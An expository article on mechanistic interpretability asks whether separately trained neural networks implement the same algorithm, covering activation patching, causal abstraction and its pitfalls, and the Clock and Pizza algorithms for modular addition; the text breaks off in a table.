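# Whether different neural networks implement the same algorithm for the same task

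## Algorithms, circuits and the tools for finding them

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs are good enough. No programmer chooses the resulting procedure, so two networks that start from different random weights, or that differ in size or design, may give the same answers by different methods. The answers alone may not reveal the difference. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internals to recover its method. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe the field's goal as a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks tend to develop the same internal mechanisms.

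*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "universality" can refer to similar learned features, similar roles for neurons or circuits, or a shared algorithm, and that the literature rarely distinguishes these. Much of the disagreement about whether networks converge comes from this ambiguity, so it helps to separate the three meanings first.

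### Function, algorithm, circuit, weights

Two machines can compute the same function with different algorithms. For example, one machine might sum the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by adding them one at a time and keeping a running total, while another computes *n*(*n*+1)/2. They return the same answer for every *n*, so they compute the same function. But an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate steps, and theirs have little in common. For *n* = 100, the first machine passes through 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on until it reaches 5,050, while the second multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and then halves it.

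The two machines always give the same outputs, but we can tell them apart by changing the values they compute along the way. Halfway through its work, the adding machine holds 1,275, the sum of the first fifty numbers. Adding 10 to that value changes the final answer from 5,050 to 5,060. The formula machine never computes a halfway total. Its intermediate value is 10,100, and adding 10 to it changes the final answer to 5,055. Nearly every method for comparing real networks uses a version of this test.

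Suppose a third machine also adds term by term but starts from 100 and works down, so its totals run 100, 199, 297. It shares an algorithm with the machine that counts up if the algorithm is described as "keep a running total", but not if it is described by the exact values the machine holds. A claim that two machines use the same algorithm is therefore incomplete until someone states the level of detail, and some of the sharpest disputes about real networks are over which level to use.

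The circuit is one level below the algorithm and consists of the components that carry out the steps and the connections between them. Two machines could both keep a running total, one with a single adding unit and the other with several units that each contribute a share of every addition. They would follow the same steps with different parts. The weights are the lowest level. Two networks can have matching circuits and different weights, and in one sense this is trivial, because one can rotate a transformer's internal vectors and adjust every matrix that touches them to match without changing its behaviour, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Trott observes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the index of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary, though the layer itself is meaningful, so anyone matching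 circuits across models has to go by depth or by how the parts relate to one another. Hardly anybody expects different networks to have the same weights, so the open questions concern algorithms and circuits.

### What is inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens*). It maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running state that the model keeps at each position in the text. The model then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic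 Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at position *i* and layer *l* as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where *a* is the contribution of the attention heads and *f* that of the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). The plus signs matter a good deal. Since every component only adds to a common sum, a researcher can take out one component's term or swap it for another and run the rest of the model forward from there.

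Attention heads move information between positions. Each head does two separable things, and Elhage and colleagues made the separation central to their analysis. It decides where to copy from: the head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one, scores each pair by how well query and key match, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It also determines what to copy: a different pair of matrices extracts some of the information at the source and adds it to the stream at the current position. In symbols, leaving out a scaling factor,

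$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j\big).$$

*A* does the matching, and *W_O W_V* does the copying. The condition *j* ≤ *i* prevents the head from using later text. A previous-token head puts nearly all its attention weight on the position just before the current one, whatever token is there.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (each is a neuron), and multiplies the results by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

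MLP layers have been harder to decompose than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their 2021 analysis and called this a major weakness. A fair amount of later work still focuses on attention heads, and "the circuit" often refers only to the heads in it.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size, which must hold everything it can use about the earlier text. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, belong to this broad family. Their update is linear in the state, roughly *s_t* = *A_t* *s_{t−1}* + *B_t* *x_t*. In Mamba, the current token influences *A_t* and *B_t*, and therefore how much of the old state is kept. To retrieve a name from forty tokens back, a transformer can use an attention head to copy it from its original position, whereas a state-space model must have kept the name in its state for all forty updates.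 Recurrent networks have no attention heads, so their circuits can't be matched to a transformer's head by head, but one can still ask whether both kinds of model follow the same steps.

### Removing and swapping parts

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, consisting of features and the weights that connect them. Features are properties of the input that the network encodes. Work on language models mostly uses coarser units than features. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used components such as attention heads as the nodes and defined a circuit as the subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. They studied indirect-object identification (IOI), in which a model given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary".

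The crudest way to test whether an attention head matters for a task is ablation, which means removing the head's contribution and checking how the network's behaviour changes. The obvious method, setting the head's output to zero, is not very good because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the head's usual average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they replaced outputs with an average over other sentences. But Rai and colleagues explain that if a head's outputs lie around a circle, their mean is the centre, a value the network may never have produced. Substituting the head's actual output on some other input avoids this problem.

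Choosing that other input with care turns ablation into activation patching. Take the John-and-Mary sentence as the clean prompt, and as the corrupted prompt the same sentence with the second "John" changed: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
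2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with its stored clean value, let the later layers recompute, and record the difference once more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching a single head brings it to 0, that head's output is enough to close half the gap. Repeating the third step for every head maps where the decisive information travels.

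The map depends on the pair of prompts. Both sentences above contain a repeated name, so a head that only detects that a name is repeated gives much the same output on each, and patching it changes little. To find such a head, one would use a corrupted sentence with no repeated name, ending in "Alice gave a drink to". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a positive result generally identifies only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts.

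They also show that the direction of patching matters. Copying clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a later component needs input from both head A and head B. Denoising either head alone restores nothing because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one does damage, so only noising finds them. If either head is enough on its own, noising one does nothing because the other still works, and only denoising finds them. Real models have this redundancy: Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the main ones fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation scores are therefore risky to compare across models, since a network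 with backups would show a weaker effect than one without, even if both normally did the work in the same way.

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which route the effect took. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, passes the altered value along only one connection and holds the alternatives fixed. This shows whether head A acts on the output directly or through head B. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths and added a score, on which 100% means that the chosen paths reproduce the original behaviour on every example and 0% means they do no better than assuming no path matters. The researchers tested the standard minimal account of induction heads (heads that continue a repeated sequence) in a two-layer transformer, measured against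 a baseline in which those heads do nothing. The account explained 28.2% of the behaviour and a first refinement raised that to 48.6%, so an account of a circuit can be broadly right and still miss about half of the behaviour.

The usual measure of a whole circuit is faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains after everything outside the circuit is ablated. In Wang and colleagues' study, the full model, GPT-2 small, gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average. Their circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of that difference, retaining 87% of it. This figure covers only heads, because the researchers left all the MLP layers running, although removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task.

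A high faithfulness score doesn't single out one circuit, either. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, each sufficient for the task. A researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness but miss half the mechanism. In practice, a smaller, cruder version of their own circuit scored about as well on faithfulness as the full one. So when two teams report different circuits for two models, the models may work differently, or the teams may have chosen different circuits from several that score well.

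These tools all locate the parts of a network that matter for a task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state explicitly that this does not yet show what the parts compute, and that the findings hold for the chosen dataset and may fail on another. Formal tests such as causal abstraction are used to get from a circuit to an algorithm, which requires a hypothesis about what each intermediate value represents and interventions that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

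### Weak and strong universality

Olah and colleagues stated the universality claim as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," and labelled it speculative. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, came from image models. They had seen neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They wrote that a proper demonstration would need to identify several features carefully, show that those same features, not merely correlated ones, recur in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them each time. Most later comparisons of language models use a weaker standard.

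The hypothesis became easier to test when Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split it in two. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that there are common principles, which each model implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. In terms of the levels above, the strong form requires matching circuits and the weak form something nearer a matching algorithm. The small networks they trained on group theory problems supported the weak form and counted against the strong one, though other researchers have since disputed which algorithm those networks use. One problem with the weak form is that "common principles" can be stated at any level of generality, and at a high enough level even the machine that counts up and the machine that counts down share them.

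Whether networks share algorithms affects how far a finding about one network applies to another. Researchers have done much of their most detailed work on toy models and small language models, because larger ones are too laborious to analyze. Rai and colleagues note that if mechanisms recur across models, those results may apply to models nobody has examined, possibly including the largest; otherwise, each model needs its own investigation for each task. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that if universality fails, researchers should shift their effort from toy models to automated methods that work directly on the systems people care about. Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits could survive such a failure, but would narrow to a handful of socially important models, which they hoped would "stop changing every year". They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons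 transfer between models and others have to be learned afresh each time.

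## Tests for whether two networks implement the same algorithm

Claiming that two networks share an algorithm requires a rule for when two computations count as the same algorithm. Computer scientists haven't agreed on such a rule even for ordinary programs, whose steps anyone can read, and the reasons for this also apply to networks.

### When two programs are the same algorithm

People usually think of an algorithm as more abstract than a program, so many programs can express one algorithm. The natural way to make this precise is an equivalence relation that sorts programs into groups, one per algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

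One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The textbook version replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller, while Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. Given 21 and 6, the textbook version moves to 6 and 3 and returns 3, while the subtracting version goes through (15, 6), (9, 6), (3, 6) and (3, 3). Most mathematicians would call both of them the Euclidean algorithm, although the subtracting version is slower and a child who hasn't learned division could do it. Translating both into a simpler language doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can turn into the same program.

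Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on what they are used for. Suppose we have programs for two functions *f* and *g* and want to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)). We can compute *g*(*x*) once and store it, which is fast but may need a lot of memory, or recompute each character of *g*(*x*) whenever the program for *f* needs it, which saves memory but takes longer. These are different algorithms if time or memory is tight, but otherwise the difference may be an implementation detail.

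Even for one person with one purpose, two algorithms that each count as the same as a third may not count as the same as each other. Quicksort picks one element of a list as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger elements, and repeats on each part. Using the median of three elements as the first pivot is a minor variation, and so is using five instead of three. But after enough of these changes, the program starts by finding the median of the entire list, which few people would still call ordinary quicksort. Similarly, a small model's method could resemble a medium model's, and the medium model's could resemble a large one's, without the small and large models sharing an algorithm.

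The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a stricter standard, called strong equivalence, for comparing minds with computer models of them. The two must go through the same steps, built from the same basic operations, and their use of time and other resources must vary with the input in the same way. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm fail this test, since for 1,000,000 and 1 the textbook version finishes in one step and the subtraction version needs 999,999. The standard is a poor fit for neural networks. A transformer does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy sum as for a hard one of the same length, so its running time is little evidence of its method. Taken literally, requiring the same basic operations would also rule out any match between a transformer and a state-space model, whatever each had learned to compute. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) offers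 another exact criterion by defining an algorithm as a set of execution traces. A network's trace would be a sequence of activation vectors, which differ between any two training runs, so researchers would first have to decide which differences to ignore.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the main formal method for making that decision. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that computes each one from others. In the network, the variables are activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition that amounts to

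$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(N_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention *i* on the network *N*. Here ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm *A*, and τ translates the network's state into a state of the algorithm. So intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation doesn't say where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and a map that reads the variable's value from that group.

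*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y*, stores the sum at some location *L*, and then adds *z*. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at *L*. The experimenter then runs it on (1, 2, 3), overwrites *L* with the saved activations, and lets the rest of the network finish. This is an interchange intervention, the same operation as activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts an exact answer. If *L* holds *x* + *y*, the network should add 4 + 5 from the first input to 3 from the second and output 12.

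An output of 12 is encouraging, but it isn't enough. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a network that stored *y* + *z* at *L* would also output 12. Taking the saved activations from (4, 5, 9) instead separates the two hypotheses:

| What *L* holds | Output with *L* taken from (4, 5, 6) | Output with *L* taken from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 9 | 9 |
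| *x* + *y* | 12 | 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 18 |

The formal claim that a network implements an algorithm requires the two to agree on every pair of inputs. With three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. In practice, researchers sample pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Swaps give stronger evidence than a probe, a separate model that learns to predict a value from the activations, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

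*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) applies this test to a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned to add three numbers perfectly. The model kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had added them all by layer 11. In between, *x* + *y* was the most accurate of the three possible partial sums, probably because *x* is available to the model when it processes *y*, but *z* is not. None of the partial sums was fully accurate, and the researchers concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs. The hypothesis that a layer carries the total got a perfect score at every layer, even where the model had not added anything. The researchers had assigned the total a region of the activations large enough to carry everything that affects the answer, so swapping that region swaps the whole problem.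 A perfect score is weak evidence for a hypothesis like this one, which has no internal steps that the test could show to be wrong.

This method can compare two networks by testing both against the same algorithm. Geiger and colleagues did something close to this in 2021 with networks that judge how two sentences relate logically. A transformer that scored 88% partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm from logic, while a recurrent network that scored 46% did not match it. These networks computed different functions, so it's unsurprising that their algorithms differed. It is harder to determine whether networks that give the same answers use the same algorithm.

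### One network, many algorithms

Passing the test for the same algorithm shows that two networks work in the same way only if each network has just one algorithm that passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is the case, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For instance, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for "first without second" and "second without first". The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

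- Starting from circuits, they deleted everything outside each candidate and kept the ones that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons in every way consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two of the 56 formulas for XOR that fit the network's depth and searched for places in the network where each one passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect placements, with some for both algorithms.

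A single network can pass the test for two incompatible algorithms, and two networks that pass the test for the same algorithm may still implement different ones. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one algorithm.

It isn't clear how far this extends to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs (the researchers also added noise to them), which leaves few chances for a wrong hypothesis to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models have far more tasks and far more neurons, and nobody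 can enumerate their circuits to see which effect is larger.

Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That may satisfy someone who wants to steer one model, but it helps less with comparing two. If each network fits both algorithm P and algorithm Q, then "they share P" and "one runs P and the other runs Q" describe them equally well.

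### How flexible the translation may be

The XOR experiments assigned variables to whole neurons. Larger networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so researchers first express the activations in new coordinates, swap the values of one or more coordinates, and convert back. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines this as a distributed interchange intervention. Researchers usually get the new coordinates by rotating the old ones, using an optimizer to adjust the rotation until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

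But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the change of coordinates to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if it can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as text is. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input and, for each possible output, have some activation that would produce it. The network must also have enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

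The rough reason is that if a layer's activations identify the input, a flexible enough function can compute *x* + *y* from them, whether or not the network ever does. After the swap, the function converts back to whatever activations make the network output the predicted answer. So the function performs the intermediate step, and the network supplies only its inputs and outputs.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia language models implement a simple algorithm for indirect-object identification. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. Non-linear maps also matched the algorithm to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000.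 An eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

The non-linear map failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences, which is a reason not to read too much into these scores. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, so testing on new material catches at least some false matches. But the maps did generalize to ordinary held-out sentences, and Sutter and colleagues leave open why.

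The standard reply is to restrict the translation, usually to linear maps. Geiger and colleagues (2025) define implementation relative to a chosen class of translations. They illustrate the problem with the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both alike, or both different). One machine uses the obvious algorithm, which compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Another machine computes the first pair's result and, separately, the final answer. Those two values determine the second pair's result, so relabelling the states makes the second machine look like the first. But to set the first pair's result in the second machine without affecting the second pair's, an experimenter would have to rewire part of the machine instead of just changing a value. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether the second machine implements the obvious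 algorithm.

The argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information, so the network is more likely to use it. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model with a non-linear encoding, but they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, using the size of each symbol's vector to encode its position. If a transformer stores a variable linearly and a recurrent network stores the same variable non-linearly, a test with linear maps will lead researchers to conclude that the algorithms differ when only the encoding does.

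Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the hypothesized variable. In one case, a subject's gender appeared to control whether a verb was singular or plural. The paper also reports tasks in which rotations failed to recover meaningful representations, while a broader class of linear maps raised the risk of finding spurious ones. No choice of restriction avoids both errors. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. It also seems reasonable to require that the map work on new inputs and that the same kind of map fail on a network with random weights.

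### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All of these tests need someone to propose an algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to compare two networks without proposing one. They call two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that each correctly describes every network the other does. They can't list every implementation, but they can sample some by altering or removing components that play no part in a network's behaviour on the task. Each resulting network should still run the same algorithm.

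Their procedure, Congruity, takes two networks and repeats the following steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit.
2. Take a variant of the first network and check whether its internal representations are closer to those of another variant of the first network or to those of a variant of the second. "Closer" here refers to how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other. Score 1 if its sibling is at least as close, and 0 otherwise.
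3. Do the same starting from the second network, and add the two scores.

If the networks share an algorithm, siblings should be closer only about half the time, so the total should average about 1 per round. If they don't, siblings should nearly always be closer, and the average approaches 2. With *s* as the sum over *n* rounds, the final score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

which is near 1 for networks that the procedure can't tell apart and near 0 for networks that it can.

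The formula can give a perfect score to two networks whose variants form clearly different groups. This can happen when the first network's variants are nearly identical and the second's are scattered widely around them. A variant of the first network is then always closer to its siblings than to the second network's variants, but a variant of the second can always be farther from its siblings than from the first network's variants. The total is 1 per round, which is a perfect score.

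Sun and Toneva checked the procedure on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms as transformers. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two detect duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 variants of each, keeping the algorithm but changing the weights and architecture. All the variants were at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same algorithm scored high against each other. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

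This is good evidence that the comparison works when the variants do run the same algorithm. For pretrained models, Sun and Toneva couldn't guarantee this. They made variants by altering components outside circuits that other researchers had found. They report that the scores broadly separate GPT-2 models from Pythia models on indirect-object identification, but that result depends on the earlier circuits being correct, and circuit-finding methods can be unstable. If a circuit leaves out something important, some of the variants may no longer run the original algorithm.

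Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret, because a score of 0.4 or 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every experiment. In another experiment, GPT-2 predicting the next token in ordinary text scored 0.48 against GPT-2 identifying parts of speech, slightly above the average among the four ways of sorting. The same model did both tasks, which may account for some of the similarity.

### What has to match, and at what level

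*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond. They may do the same job (functional), sit at the same depth (positional), appear at the same point in training (developmental), connect to other components in the same way (relational), or occupy the same region of weight space (configurational). Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum. Induction heads correspond well across models in the first four ways. Models of various sizes have them, usually at similar relative depths. They also follow similar courses during training and work with a previous-token head.

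Circuits can match on one of these axes and not on another. Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds of each. The behaviour emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all of them, though somewhat earlier in larger models. The position of the heads varied considerably more than the timing, so the claim that every seed has the same circuit is about right for when the heads appear but too strong for where they are. Trott cautions that he measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what they do for the model.

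Whether two networks implement the same algorithm also depends on the level of detail, as it did for the machines that count up and down. Sun and Toneva's four sorting networks run one algorithm under a coarse description and four under a finer one. Some of them sort upwards and some downwards. Blass and colleagues had used nearly the same example, in which one can regard increasing and decreasing sorts as one algorithm with different formatting of the output, or as one algorithm applied to two orderings. Sun and Toneva say "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" because they found that a definition without a chosen level of abstraction has pathological consequences.

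Two networks that match at a fine level of description also match at coarser levels, but networks that differ at a fine level may still match at a coarser one. For example, two networks may both add *x*, *y* and *z* but do it in different orders. Small networks trained on modular addition are the most thoroughly examined case. Researchers reported two different algorithms in them, but a later, more abstract account based on the Chinese remainder theorem treats both as the same algorithm.

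## Modular addition: two algorithms found by reverse engineering small networks

In modular addition, *a* + *b* modulo *p* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 gives 3. Researchers usually train small networks on this task with a prime *p* such as 59 or 113. Each number from 0 to *p* − 1 is a separate token, so the network starts with no information about which numbers are neighbours. It has to score all *p* possible answers.

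The task suits complete reverse engineering. With *p* = 113 there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run the network on all of them and tabulate any internal value as a function of *a* and *b*. A one-layer transformer can learn it perfectly. Sines and cosines are the standard tools for quantities that wrap around, so researchers have a good idea of what to look for in the tables.

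### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the pairs for *p* = 113. The networks memorized these pairs early on but started to get the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delay researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the trained network's algorithm, which later work named Clock and which has three steps.

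1. Place each number on a circle. The number *a* goes to the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and the network stores it as the vector (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers go round the circle in order, and with *k* = 5 each number is five places on from the one before.
2. Add the two angles. The network holds coordinates and not angles, so it needs the trigonometric identities

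$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. Score every candidate answer *c* by how close its angle is to the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The score is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo *p*. For each *c*, cos *wc* and sin *wc* are fixed numbers, so the third step needs only a matrix multiplication.

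On a 12-hour dial with *k* = 1 and angles measured from 12, the number 2 is at 60° and 3 is at 90°. The identities combine their vectors, (0.5, 0.87) and (0, 1), into (−0.87, 0.5), which is at 150°, the position of 5. The answer 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.87, and 11, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The second step multiplies a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight, which can depend on both numbers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weight on *a* was close to 0.5 plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. In two of the four heads, the copied vector consisted mostly of waves at the same frequency, so the head's output contained the required products. The other two heads seemed only to amplify the embeddings.

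The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The embedding had sizeable components at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five predicted score patterns explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss (the error that training minimizes) by 70%. When the researchers replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas that each used waves of a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3%.

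A single frequency would be enough, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of the 113 steps in a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2 and the wrong one about 0.01. Further frequencies lower the scores of other wrong answers that come close.

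Four more networks with different seeds used the same algorithm at different frequencies, as weak universality predicts. For instance, one used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

Clock may also extend to multiplication. Earlier work on networks that multiply modulo *p* found a dense mix of frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mix to the waves chosen for the analysis. When *p* is prime, every non-zero number is a power of some fixed number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The paper reports that when the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the network turns out to add on a circle, as in Clock.

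### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm uses attention to multiply. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when attention can't do this. They trained two models with *p* = 59. Model A is a one-layer transformer with constant attention, which always gives *a* and *b* equal weight and so can only add their embeddings. Model B has ordinary attention. Both models placed the numbers on circles.

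Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives their midpoint, which is inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The midpoint's direction is half the angle that the network needs. Its distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When the cosine is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre.

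Doubling the midpoint's angle corrects both the halved angle and the sign. On the dial, the midpoint of 2 and 3 is 0.97 from the centre at 75°, which doubles to 150°, the position of 5. The sum 8 + 9 is also 5 on the dial, and the midpoint of 8 and 9 is at 255°, exactly opposite the first. Doubling gives 510°, which is again 150°. All pairs that sum to 5 have midpoints on this line through the centre. The points nearer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

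The network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), then |*x*| − |*y*| approximates the first coordinate of the doubled point, and the same operation on axes turned by 45° approximates the second. An MLP with ReLU neurons, which keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero, can easily compute absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). For 2 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.93) and the approximation gives (−0.68, 0.35), an angle of about 153°. The exact answer, 5, is at 150° and the nearest other answers are 30° away from it, so the network still chooses 5.

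The third step is the same as in Clock, and the resulting score is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues prove that a factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) appears in any combination of the two embeddings that is linear and treats *a* and *b* alike, so it is a consequence of adding the embeddings and not of how the network doubles the angle. It shrinks the gap between the right answer and its rivals when the two inputs are far apart:

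| Sum on the dial | Midpoint length | Midpoint direction | Doubled direction | Lead of the right answer in Pizza | Lead in Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.97 | 75° | 150° | 0.13 | 0.13 |
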